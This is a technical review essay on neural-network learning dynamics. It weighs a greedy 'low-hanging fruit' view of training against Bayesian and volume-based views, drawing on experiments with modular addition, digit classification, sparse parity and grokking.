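The digit-and-pattern result is evidence against a preference for simplicity so strict that the network would learn only one circuit, but not against a preference that weighs simplicity against fit. With the toy numbers and 10,000 training examples, the second circuit improves the total log-probability of the labels by about 2,070. A standard Bayesian approximation subtracts half the logarithm of the number of examples for each constraint, or about 460 for 100 constraints. A learner that weighed simplicity against fit in this way would therefore also keep both circuits. The experiment can't separate the two hypotheses because it didn't include a simpler solution that the network could not learn in parts.

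### When one feature is much easier

The prediction covers only solutions of comparable complexity, and an earlier experiment shows that this restriction matters. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was again enough to classify the image. The networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference.

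A greedy learner could behave this way, because telling a zero from a one is so easy that the digit circuit leaves almost no loss for a photograph circuit to remove. But Shah and colleagues found the same preference where the simple feature left plenty of loss. In one artificial dataset, a single threshold on one input could classify at most 95% of cases correctly. Each of the other inputs could classify every case correctly, but only with several thresholds. Networks still relied exclusively on the simple input, even though SGD quickly learns features that need several thresholds when no simpler feature is available.

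The low-hanging fruit prior explains why the network learns the simple feature first, but not why training stops there. The simple input is uninformative on only 10% of examples, so once the network has learned it, the slope towards the other features comes mainly from those examples and may be too weak. Memorising those examples may also be easier than learning another feature. Either explanation would reconcile the hypothesis with this result, but then the complexity of two features wouldn't be enough to predict whether a network learns both.

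### Several Fourier circuits in one network

The second experiment used modular addition. Vaintrob and Panickssery trained a version of a network that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had analysed, and it formed several *Fourier circuits*. Each circuit has a frequency k and represents the number a as the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where p is the modulus. It adds a and b by adding their angles, then scores each candidate answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is correct.

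One ideal circuit already ranks the right answer first, but by a small margin. For p = 53 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.993. Adding a circuit of frequency 10 raises the right answer's score to 2, while the best wrong answer scores only 1.77, because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on the other. The lead grows from 0.007 to 0.23, so the network gives the right answer a much higher probability, which lowers the loss.

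In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for using several frequencies. In the two-layer networks they studied, a neuron gives almost no signal for some pairs of inputs and adds noise that favours wrong answers. The weak pairs differ between frequencies. With many neurons at different frequencies and phases, most of the noise cancels and the correct answer wins what they call a majority vote.

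The number of circuits also depends on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counted how many of the strongest frequencies a network for p = 31 needed to keep 95% of its accuracy. The average was 6.7 with ordinary backpropagation and the Adam optimiser, and 9.3 with a different learning rule.

These circuits may not be separate solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks with different frequencies implement the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders under several divisors. If so, modular addition is weak evidence that networks collect alternative solutions. It is still good evidence that they build a solution from pieces, since each frequency is useful alone and adding a second improves the result. But as in the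 digit experiment, nobody showed that a simpler indivisible algorithm was available and that training failed to learn it.

### Sloped canyons

Vaintrob and Panickssery also examined the loss around the trained networks. Very close to the solution, the loss was approximately quadratic, and the directions that preserved a single circuit looked much like random high-curvature directions. Further out, they found a separate canyon for each circuit. The floor of each canyon was a local minimum in every direction except along the canyon, which sloped down to the point where all the circuits worked together.

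A formula with two variables has the same features. Let x measure how far circuit A is from complete, and y the same for circuit B. If either circuit were enough to solve the task perfectly, the loss could be

L = x²y²

This is zero along both axes, so both canyons are flat. A network that completes circuit B reaches y = 0, where the slope with respect to x is zero, so circuit A never forms, however incomplete it is.

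Suppose instead that each circuit leaves some errors that the other can correct:

L = x²y² + 0.1(x² + y²)

With B complete and A absent, at x = 1 and y = 0, the loss is 0.1 and its slope with respect to x is 0.2. Gradient descent then reduces x until both circuits work. The slope of the canyon is the same effect as the fall from 0.23 to 0.023 in the digit calculation. Near the solution, x²y² is negligible and the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl, so the canyons disappear.

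The second formula also shows how circuits can form in sequence. If B starts half complete, at x = 1 and y = 0.5, then y initially shrinks about three times as fast as x, relative to their sizes. Training first approaches the canyon where B works, then follows the canyon floor towards A.

Flat canyons are still a useful approximation. In *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Vaintrob and Panickssery used them to explain why networks with four circuits and networks with seven had nearly the same learning coefficient. If each circuit has its own flat set of near-solutions, the point where these sets cross has the same coefficient as each set alone. They conceded that this account is too simple at a finer level of error, because a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than one would expect from its parts. So the canyons may look flat at a coarse level of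 error but still slope enough at a finer one for gradient descent to follow.

### Circuits that form in pairs

A purely greedy search should find circuits one at a time, at unrelated moments. Vaintrob and Panickssery expected the times to follow a Poisson process, the standard model of independent random events. Their modular addition networks formed circuits in sequence, but two or three often appeared at or near the same time. They reported this as a complication for their hypothesis and had not yet analysed it statistically.

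Circuits can form at nearly the same time by chance. If five circuits form at independent random times during a training run, the probability that at least two form within 1% of the run's length of each other is about 18%. For seven circuits, it is about 35%. Chance could therefore explain an occasional pair, but frequent pairs and triples would be hard to explain by chance.

The formula for sloped canyons allows pairs without any extra assumption. If both circuits start equally far from complete, x and y shrink together and training goes straight down the middle. The formula doesn't explain why two circuits should so often be equally advanced.

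### What "cheapest" means in two-layer networks

Two years later, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) came closest to a theory of greedy learning in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. They studied two-layer networks with very small starting weights. At first, every neuron is *dormant*, contributing almost nothing to the output. Each dormant neuron independently turns towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error, while the loss stays nearly flat. The first neuron to grow large becomes active, and the loss drops as the active neurons adjust to one another. The neurons that are still dormant then turn towards the error that is left, and the process repeats.

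For modular addition, this predicts the order in which the network learns frequencies. Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed list of values, rather than by its own input, and chose the list so that some frequencies were stronger than others. With p = 20, their list contained three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. By their formula, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The maximum correlation between a neuron and the error is proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes that correlation eight times smaller.

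This gives the hypothesis a precise meaning in one setting, but Vaintrob and Panickssery meant something different. All three frequencies need the same kind of circuit with the same number of constraints, so effective dimension can't explain the order. The easiest piece to learn is the one that correlates most strongly with the remaining error.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to other operations that combine elements of a finite group, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon, and to sequences of more than two elements. The pieces here are the group's *irreducible representations*, the smallest sets of matrices that reproduce part of its structure. Two-layer networks again learn them one at a time, provided the quantities that determine the order all differ.

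The usual version of modular addition violates that condition because it gives each number its own input, which makes every frequency equally strong. The theory therefore predicts no particular order. This may be why circuits arrive in pairs and triples, since only the random starting weights distinguish them. He et al. studied this symmetric case with small starting weights and found that all frequencies grow in parallel within each neuron. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually the one that starts out larger and better aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. In their network of 512 neurons for p = 23, different neurons settled on different frequencies, and together they covered all eleven.

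So circuits need not form one by one, even when training is greedy at the level of each neuron. This matters more for the low-hanging fruit prior than for Vaintrob's claim about learnability, which requires each piece to have its own slope in the loss. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each frequency in each neuron initially grows at a rate that depends only on its own weights, so every piece has such a slope, although the pieces all form at once.

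Training conditions can also change the pattern. For p = 97, *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) found that a penalty on the size of the network's internal activity made Fourier structure form gradually, starting with low frequencies. Strong weight decay made it appear abruptly, concentrated in two or three frequencies.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) reports that Muon, a recent optimiser, learns features in parallel when each step uses all the data, but one at a time when small batches add enough noise.

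### Deeper networks and natural data

The argument that shallow steps can add up to a deep computation has much less support. Marchetti and colleagues proved that the number of neurons a two-layer network needs to combine a sequence of group elements grows exponentially with the sequence's length. For a cyclic group of ten elements, their formula gives 30 neurons for a sequence of length two and about 28,000 for length ten. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, can use the same number of neurons for any length because it combines the elements one after another. But they built that solution by hand and did not prove that gradient descent finds it.

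They also trained recurrent networks, which acquired one representation at a time and developed weights similar to the hand-built ones. This is partial evidence that training can find a sequential algorithm in stages. However, each new piece worked across the whole sequence, and the depth came from the recurrent architecture rather than from the stages. The experiment therefore doesn't show the process Vaintrob and Panickssery proposed, in which a network stacks new circuits on the outputs of old ones.

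Learning also happens in stages in theories of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. In the simplified model of *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), attention heads become active one at a time. Each learns the most prominent feature that remains, and the loss drops each time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing such behaviour throughout training as an open problem for deeper networks in general.

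Evidence from natural data is more indirect. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, reviews findings that image classifiers first learn differences between the average images of each class, then correlations between pixels, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models form a circuit that predicts each word from the previous one. The low-hanging fruit prior predicts this order, but *Position* points out another possible cause. Networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and in natural data these may happen to be the simple ones. Telling these explanations apart would require data in which some simple patterns are rare and some complicated ones are common.

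## Bayesian learning and gradient descent: what can be represented but not reached

If training takes the easiest available step each time, its path through weight space determines which solution it finds. A rival view holds that the path hardly matters, because some solutions fill a much larger share of weight space than others and training is more likely to find those. On this view, training approximates a *Bayesian learner*, which weighs every setting of the weights by its prior probability and its fit to the data. A Bayesian learner does not move from one setting to another, so it does not need simpler pieces of the target that each reduce the loss.

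The simplest version of Bayesian learning draws random weights, checks them against the training examples and keeps the first draw that fits. How often it returns a given function depends only on what share of the fitting weights produce that function. Chiang and colleagues tried this procedure, which they called Guess and Check, and in 2022 proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that networks generalise because good solutions take up more of the weight space than bad ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that each region of good solutions can be small, as long as there are enough such regions with similar test performance.

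An older argument for the same view compares the weights under SGD to a particle jostled by heat. They would move like one if the noise in SGD had a constant size and were equally strong in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues that SGD would then resemble Bayesian sampling, which picks each minimum in proportion to the evidence for it. But real SGD noise differs between directions, and even a jostled particle needs time to find a small region, possibly exponential time for a long parity.

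### A million networks trained on digits

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two learners function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and repeated the training a million times from new random weights. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each distinct list of answers, of about 10³⁰ possible, as one function. They also drew a million samples from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior.

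The two samples largely agreed. The 913 functions that appeared in both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each set, and a function's frequencies in the two sets typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian learner. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because the architecture favours simple functions, and that SGD adds only smaller corrections.

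They explain the match heuristically. If the volumes of different functions vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the set of starting points that lead to a function should roughly follow its volume. The match should therefore be worse when the volumes are less unequal, and it was worse after they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions common to both samples then accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. The test error was 5.8% for the Bayesian learner and 13.4% for the trained networks.

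The result is impressive for digits, but it is weak evidence about parity. Rough solutions help a digit classifier, so the task would not obstruct a learner that needs partial successes. The Bayesian estimate also relied on the theory of infinitely wide networks under the usual scaling of the weights. In that limit a network behaves like a method with fixed features, which needs more than polynomially many examples to learn parities. Both learners would therefore be guessing on a long parity, and the experiment could not show what a Bayesian network with adaptable features would do.

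### Does the match survive direct sampling?

Guess and Check avoids the infinite-width approximation, but the number of draws it needs rises so quickly with the number of examples that it only works on tiny datasets. Chiang and colleagues had reported that the networks it finds generalise about as well as those trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to poor starting weights. For each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that fitted the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. With each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. Such large weights produce large outputs, so once every training image is classified correctly, the loss is close to zero and SGD practically stops.

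With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Random sampling didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of these networks leaves their classifications unchanged. So in this setting SGD consistently finds functions that fill only a small part of the fitting region. Making the networks wider helped SGD but left random sampling mostly unaffected, while making them deeper hurt both similarly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves something similar for matrix factorisation, a simplified model that represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices. The volume hypothesis fails there when the width is large compared with the depth, and holds in the reverse case.

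Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data also mattered. Yang and colleagues had used larger training sets and found that typical fitting networks often generalised as well as optimised ones, or better. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. These weights have too many possible settings to check them all, so they estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk in which each visit to a combination adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to enter it again. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is.

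They did this for 30, 300 and 600 training images of digits or clothing, and SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. Mingard and colleagues had also seen a closer match when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Some of this convergence would occur with any two competent learners, since both end up near the right answer.

All these tests concern which solution a learner ends up with among those that fit the training data. Volume could determine that even if training had to build each of those solutions step by step. The conflict with Vaintrob's claim arises only if volume also determines which targets training can learn at all.

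### Few examples, many guesses

A Bayesian learner needs surprisingly few examples to pick out a rare function. Suppose random weights compute the target with probability 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). A function that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits 8,000 random examples with probability at most 0.9^8000, or about 10^(−366). So on average, the inaccurate functions that fit all the examples have a total prior probability of at most 10^(−366), far below the target's. The learner will almost certainly choose a function that is right on more than 90% of inputs.

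The number of examples needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the target's rarity, but Guess and Check would still need about 10³⁰¹ draws to find the target. The definition of a Bayesian learner leaves out the computation this search takes. Gradient descent has to actually find the target, and it can avoid such a long search only if the loss slopes toward it.

Subset parity separates Bayesian learning from gradient descent because the examples identify the subset, but noisy gradients don't lead to it. Zach Furman gave a second case, the *pseudorandom function*, in the comments on his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*. Such a function uses a short secret key to turn each input into an output that looks like a coin toss. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but no polynomial-time procedure without the key should be able to tell it from true randomness.

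As with parity, a few hundred examples are enough to identify a 128-bit key. A large enough network can encode the function and its key in its weights, so a Bayesian learner gives that solution some prior probability and settles on it after few examples. But checking the keys one by one at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Furman argues by contradiction that training can't succeed. If SGD could learn such functions in polynomial time, someone could train a network on some of the outputs of an unknown source of bits and test it on new inputs. The network would be right half the time if the source were truly random, and more often if it were pseudorandom. This procedure would distinguish the two, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

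This obstacle is more general than the one in parity, which algebra or a purpose-built starting network can overcome. No polynomial-time training procedure can learn pseudorandom functions without being given the key.

Pseudorandom functions also fit Vaintrob's claim. If a polynomial-time learner could find any piece that measurably lowered the population loss, that piece alone would distinguish the function from random bits. So no such learner can find one, and training fails, as the claim predicts. But this is weak support, because the argument applies equally to learners that don't proceed step by step.

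### Small circuits from polynomial data

The calculation with 8,000 examples assumed a prior probability for the target. In real networks, that probability depends on the architecture and the scale of the weights, and for some choices it may be far too small. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) found a scaling that works for every target a small network can compute.

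They use *mean-field* scaling, in which the output is the average over the N units of the last hidden layer. They also weight the training loss in proportion to N, so that the data still influence a very wide network. As N goes to infinity, the features in this layer still adapt to the labels, whereas under the usual scaling they stay fixed.

They measure the difficulty of a target by its *reduced entropy* s. The prior probability of computing the target to a given accuracy shrinks like e^(−Ns) as the network's width N grows, so s is roughly the negative log of that probability per unit of width. For targets on d bits and networks of a fixed depth, their theorem shows that if s grows at most polynomially in d, Bayesian networks of polynomial or infinite width learn the target from polynomially many random examples. The growth of s is at most polynomial exactly when some network of polynomial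 width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that vanishes as d grows.

One direction of the proof copies a small network into a large one. Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and takes 20 bits as input. The large network has a group of clones for each of these units, and a clone only has to have the right average connection to each group in the layer before. By the proof's count, this constrains at most 31 numbers per unit: 20 input weights, 10 group averages and one output weight. The other weights can stay random, because their effects nearly cancel when the clones in a group behave alike. The limit of 31 is therefore the same whether the large network has a thousand units or a billion.

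The other direction starts with an infinitely wide network that has learned the target and builds a small network from polynomially many of its units. In each layer, Vaintrob and Hänni keep the few directions in which the data have changed the units substantially and replace everything else with fresh random noise. They prove that the small network's output stays close to the original's on all 2^d inputs, not just on average.

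This learner can learn nearly everything it can represent. A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity, so a suitably scaled Bayesian network learns long parities from a polynomial number of examples. The same holds for any pseudorandom function that a small network of fixed depth can compute. If training fails on such a target, the difficulty must therefore lie in the search, as Vaintrob claims, and not in the network's size or the information in the examples.

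The theorem assumes uniformly random Boolean inputs and bounded activation functions, which excludes standard ReLU units. Its bounds are polynomial only for a fixed depth, because the exponent grows with the number of layers. If the bound were the number of input bits raised to the power of the depth, 100 input bits would require a million examples at depth 3 and 10²⁰ at depth 10. Vaintrob and Hänni don't present the result as a theorem about circuit complexity, because their constructions track circuit size but don't preserve depth. They also don't claim that ordinary training finds the Bayesian posterior.

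### Bushnaq, Hänni and Vaintrob on Solomonoff induction

Before the parity post, Vaintrob and Hänni debated the Bayesian view with Lucius Bushnaq. The three published their group chat, with Bushnaq's slides, as *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. Solomonoff induction predicts using all programs that fit the data, giving shorter ones more weight. Bushnaq suggested that fitting a large network by local optimisation might be a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of this.

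The argument is again about volume. If a function needs only 20 bits of a 100-bit program, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs of that length compute it. A function that needs 50 bits has only 2⁵⁰ such programs. A program chosen uniformly at random is therefore about a billion times more likely to compute the simpler function. Similarly, a simple function constrains fewer of a network's weights and so fills more of weight space.

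Hänni objected that a local search can be unable to reach a simple idea. One example was the wheel, which humans invented by thinking but evolution struggles to produce. The other was subset parity. Mingard and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from biology, where evolution tends to find the RNA shapes that random sampling also produces most often. The wheel and RNA examples are compatible if small changes to a molecule can lead from one working shape to another but a partly formed wheel is useless.

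Bushnaq replied that a learner can move locally from moment to moment without being confined to local search in the long run. Someone designing a car may first work on an idealised problem in which wheels turn without an engine, then return to the original problem with a better starting point. This describes well how people get past such obstacles, but it involves changing the problem, which a network trained on fixed parity examples can't do.

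Vaintrob objected more directly that training does not sample from the Bayesian prior, because what a network learns depends heavily on what SGD can find. At each moment, training tends to move the network to the most efficient solution that is a small change from its current one. A solution therefore needs a "learning story" that links it to a generic starting point. Vaintrob planned a post on this, and the parity post's claim amounts to a list of what such a story must contain.

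Vaintrob also gave the example of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, where training tends to find a more modular solution than the most efficient one. Vaintrob added that gradient descent can later edit a modular but clumsy algorithm into a better one. This agrees with the low-hanging fruit prior, but Vaintrob also made the stronger claim that the solution the Bayesian prior predicts can't be learned in any interesting real-world case. That is hard to accept without qualification given the digit experiments, unless such small tasks don't count as interesting.

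Bushnaq agreed that findability matters and described the slides as a deliberately simplified first approximation. Despite the objection, Hänni thought part of the comparison was worth keeping. A network trained on group operations adds up many small circuits, each only slightly better than guessing, and Solomonoff induction also pools the predictions of many programs instead of relying on the shortest one. Hänni noted a likely, measurable difference. If training selects circuits that compensate for each other's errors, the share of circuits that err should vary less from input to input than if the circuits were drawn independently.

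According to a comment under the exchange, apparently also by Hänni, a proof of Bushnaq's picture would still need to show that choosing uniformly among all circuits up to some size favours simple functions, as it does for programs. This may be false for some kinds of circuit. The proof would also need to show that random network weights behave like random circuits. The commenter doubts this for infinitely wide networks under the usual scaling, because such networks don't learn intermediate variables. The 2026 theorem proves part of the second requirement by changing the scaling, but it doesn't show how gradient descent would find the circuits.

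### Paths between programs

Furman's essay suggests what an answer might look like. If the network could change its output directly, it could move in a straight line from its current function to the target. After it had covered a fraction t of the distance, the squared error would be (1 − t)² of its initial value, so the error would decrease along the whole path. But a network can only change its function by changing its weights, so Furman asks which of these direct paths the weights make available.

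Furman hypothesizes that programs with shared structure lie close together in weight space, with direct paths between them, but calls this idea speculative and imprecise. If simple programs also lie on the way to more complicated ones, gradient descent could build a program gradually, without searching through all possible programs. It would then learn in stages and favor simpler programs.

Gradient descent can fail to reach a solution even when a path that never raises the loss leads to it. Parity is an example. A network whose output weights are all zero, which is an ordinary starting point, outputs zero whatever its hidden weights are. Its hidden units can therefore be changed into those that parity requires without changing the loss. Raising the output weights then lowers the loss steadily from 0.5 to 0. Gradient descent can't follow this path because the loss is flat along the first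 stretch, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change the hidden units.

The same construction works for any target the network can represent. The hypothesis therefore excludes something only if it requires a path to have a detectable slope along most of its length, with any flat stretch short enough to cross by chance. Furman's essay doesn't specify how direct a path has to be, but the leap gives one answer for targets made of a few bits.

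Because SGD follows a path, the order of learning also matters. A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whatever order the examples arrive in, but with SGD, as Furman put it in the comments, "learning earlier things shapes what things you learn later". For example, a network that has learned x₁ + x₁x₂ needs to find only one new bit to learn x₁x₂x₃, whereas a fresh network would need to find three at once. Early learning can presumably also hinder later learning, since a network that has settled on one solution may have little gradient towards another.

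Bushnaq, Vaintrob and Furman all accept that volume matters but doesn't guarantee that training can reach a solution. Vaintrob called the Bayesian prior "still very valuable" to study, though less important than learnability. Furman thought there was a good chance that a purely Bayesian account is about 80% of the story, and took pseudorandom functions as proof that something is missing. They disagree about how much the missing part matters for ordinary tasks. Digit classification can't settle this, because SGD and Bayesian learning can both easily make early progress on it. A better test would compare SGD with a Bayesian network that learns features, on a task that a small circuit can solve but where learning some of the circuit's steps doesn't immediately reduce the loss.

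## Targets learned while the loss looks flat

Ordinary networks learn sparse parities, even though the loss barely falls for most of the run. In this task, the label is the parity of k secret bits out of n, with k small and fixed. No function that ignores even one of the secret bits predicts the label better than chance, so if every piece of a solution had to reduce the loss, networks should not be able to learn this task.

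### Sparse parity

In the founding result, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested all combinations of 10, 20 or 30 input bits, k = 2, 3 or 4 secret bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. Every training step used fresh random examples. They tried fifteen network designs, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 units, single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped activation, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. Transformers, and two-layer networks with the minimum of k units, also succeeded but needed batches of 16 or more.

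The number of steps grew as n^O(k), a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k. A learner that relies on noisy averages needs on the order of n^k queries, so SGD came fairly close to the best possible for a learner of this type. This is still roughly as much computation as trying every subset of size k. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 subsets, which a computer testing a million per second would finish in a fiftieth of a second. For n = 100 and k = 10 there are about 1.7×10¹³, and the same computer would need about 200 days.

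In nearly all the designs, the error stayed close to 50% for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. The exceptions were two-layer networks with a polynomial activation and at least 100 units, whose error fell steadily from the beginning.

### How the gradient separates the secret bits

Barak and colleagues explain the success with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Bits are ±1, so the target is the product of the k secret bits. The slope on weight i depends on the average of the target times xᵢ over inputs with a positive sum, where the neuron is active. If bit i is secret, xᵢ appears twice and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The sum is positive when most bits are +1, and this majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones.

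For 51 bits, four of them secret, the standard formula for these correlations gives a slope of about 0.0011 on each secret bit and 0.00007 on each of the others. One exact gradient step therefore moves the four secret weights about sixteen times as far as the rest, even though this neuron could never compute the parity by itself. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two slopes a *Fourier gap*. For n bits with k secret, the gap from this starting point is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it, up to logarithmic factors.

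A rough calculation shows why the loss stays flat while the gradient is already useful. Suppose each of a neuron's n input weights is about 1/√n. The neuron's correlation with the target is then roughly the product of the k relevant weights, but the slope on each of those weights is larger, roughly the product of the other k − 1. For n = 50 and k = 3, the correlation is about 0.003 and the slope about 0.02. Detecting the slope takes around 2,500 examples, and detecting the correlation around 125,000. Even the best possible use of that correlation would lower the half-squared loss from 0.5 by only about 0.000004.

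Barak and colleagues calculated exactly how the growth of the relevant weights accelerates in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum is taken over a separate group of inputs containing one secret bit, and all weights start at 1. With exact gradients the irrelevant weights never move, and for k = 3 each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w². If each group has 10,000 inputs, w has to reach about 35 before the error drops below 49%, and by then about 97% of the time needed to reach perfect accuracy has passed. With 100 inputs per group, about two thirds of that time has passed when the error drops below 49%.

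### Is it just random search?

SGD might instead wander blindly until it happens upon the right subset, which would also take n^O(k) steps if it somehow tried only small subsets. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject this:

- Nothing in the networks favours small subsets, and random starting weights are close to a correct solution only with probability exponentially small in n. Blind search through the weights should therefore take exponentially long, whatever the value of k.
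- A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one. In a million training runs, none succeeded much sooner than usual.
- Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples.
- For larger n, the exponent got worse, which would not happen in an exhaustive search of the subsets.

If the units were searching independently, a thousand of them should find the answer much faster than one, but beyond a certain width, adding units hardly shortened training. The distance of the weights from their starting values also grew throughout the plateau, in a way that distinguished training on parity from training on noise.

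The proofs cover less than the experiments. The theorem for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks requires an even k, starting weights of ±1 and batches of at least about n^k examples, enough to distinguish the secret bits after one step. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total number of examples from about n^(k+1) to about n^(k−1). For n = 50 and k = 3, that is a reduction from 6 million to 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each example supplies one slope for each of the n inputs, so the total number of queries is about n^k, which matches the lower bound.

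They used sign SGD, in which a weight moves by a fixed amount if its gradient exceeds a threshold and otherwise only shrinks through weight decay. The solution has one unit for each pattern of signs on the secret bits. For k = 2, the four units combine to 2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)², which equals 8x₁x₂. With batches of about n^(k−1) examples, training takes only about log n steps, so the length of the plateau depends partly on the batch size. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that larger networks can often learn from fewer examples.

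### What sparse parity does to the claim

Sparse parity only technically satisfies the quantitative reading of Vaintrob's claim. That reading requires the loss to fall by at least one over some polynomial in n, and for fixed k the early falls, at around n^(−k), are that large. But a learner would need more examples to detect the first of these falls than to learn the whole parity. If "reduces the loss" means a reduction the learner could measure, sparse parity is a counterexample.

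The claim is easier to defend if all k bits count as one piece, as they do in measuring a target's leap. That piece reduces the loss once it is complete, and the learner can find it because the gradient is usable along the way. The claim then requires a usable gradient rather than visible progress, which is close to what the lower bounds for noisy gradient descent require.

The structural reading fails for sparse parity. Halfway through the plateau, the network gives somewhat more weight to the right bits, but it contains no sub-computation of parity that helps with the task. Barak and colleagues also describe a deeper network with a polynomial activation. It never beats chance when trained one layer at a time, but becomes nearly perfect when all layers are trained together. So its layers aren't pieces that each improve performance when added, either.

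### Grokking: when the training loss has nowhere to go

*Grokking* is generalisation that happens long after a network has fitted its training examples. In modular addition, accuracy on unseen pairs rises to nearly 100% only when Fourier circuits replace memorised answers, which can happen thousands of steps after the network has fitted the training pairs. The training loss is already close to zero by then, so it is not obvious what the new circuits could reduce.

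Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the pressure towards a general circuit comes from weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. They propose that grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn.

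In a simplified version of their model, both circuits support the right answer on training examples, with strengths g (general) and m (memorising). On new examples, the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer. It also needs twice the weight norm for the same strength, so the squared norm of the network is g² + 4m².

| g | m | Lead of the right answer, training examples | Lead of the right answer, new examples | Squared norm |
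|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 400 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | −8 | 325 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 125 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 80 |

The network's training loss is the same in every row. The penalty falls smoothly as strength moves to the general circuit, and accuracy on new examples jumps when g exceeds m.

The result is different in a three-layer network, where outputs grow with the cube of the weights. By the same reasoning, the squared norm becomes g^(2/3) + 4m^(2/3), so a general circuit that supplies less than about 1.5% of the total strength increases the penalty as it grows. In this version, weight decay can favour a general circuit that already exists, but the training loss has to start it.

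### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example, while a general circuit should stay equally efficient. They measured the efficiency of memorising circuits in networks trained on random labels, and that of general circuits in networks that relied almost entirely on Fourier circuits. Both results matched the predictions.

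There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned from all the pairs and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed, even though the networks saw no new examples. The researchers called this *ungrokking*. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory, because without the theory hardly anyone would have expected a network to lose a perfect solution this way.

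The fourth prediction was that networks near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and only middling accuracy. At least six of 200 runs did. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows this result but doesn't strictly imply it.

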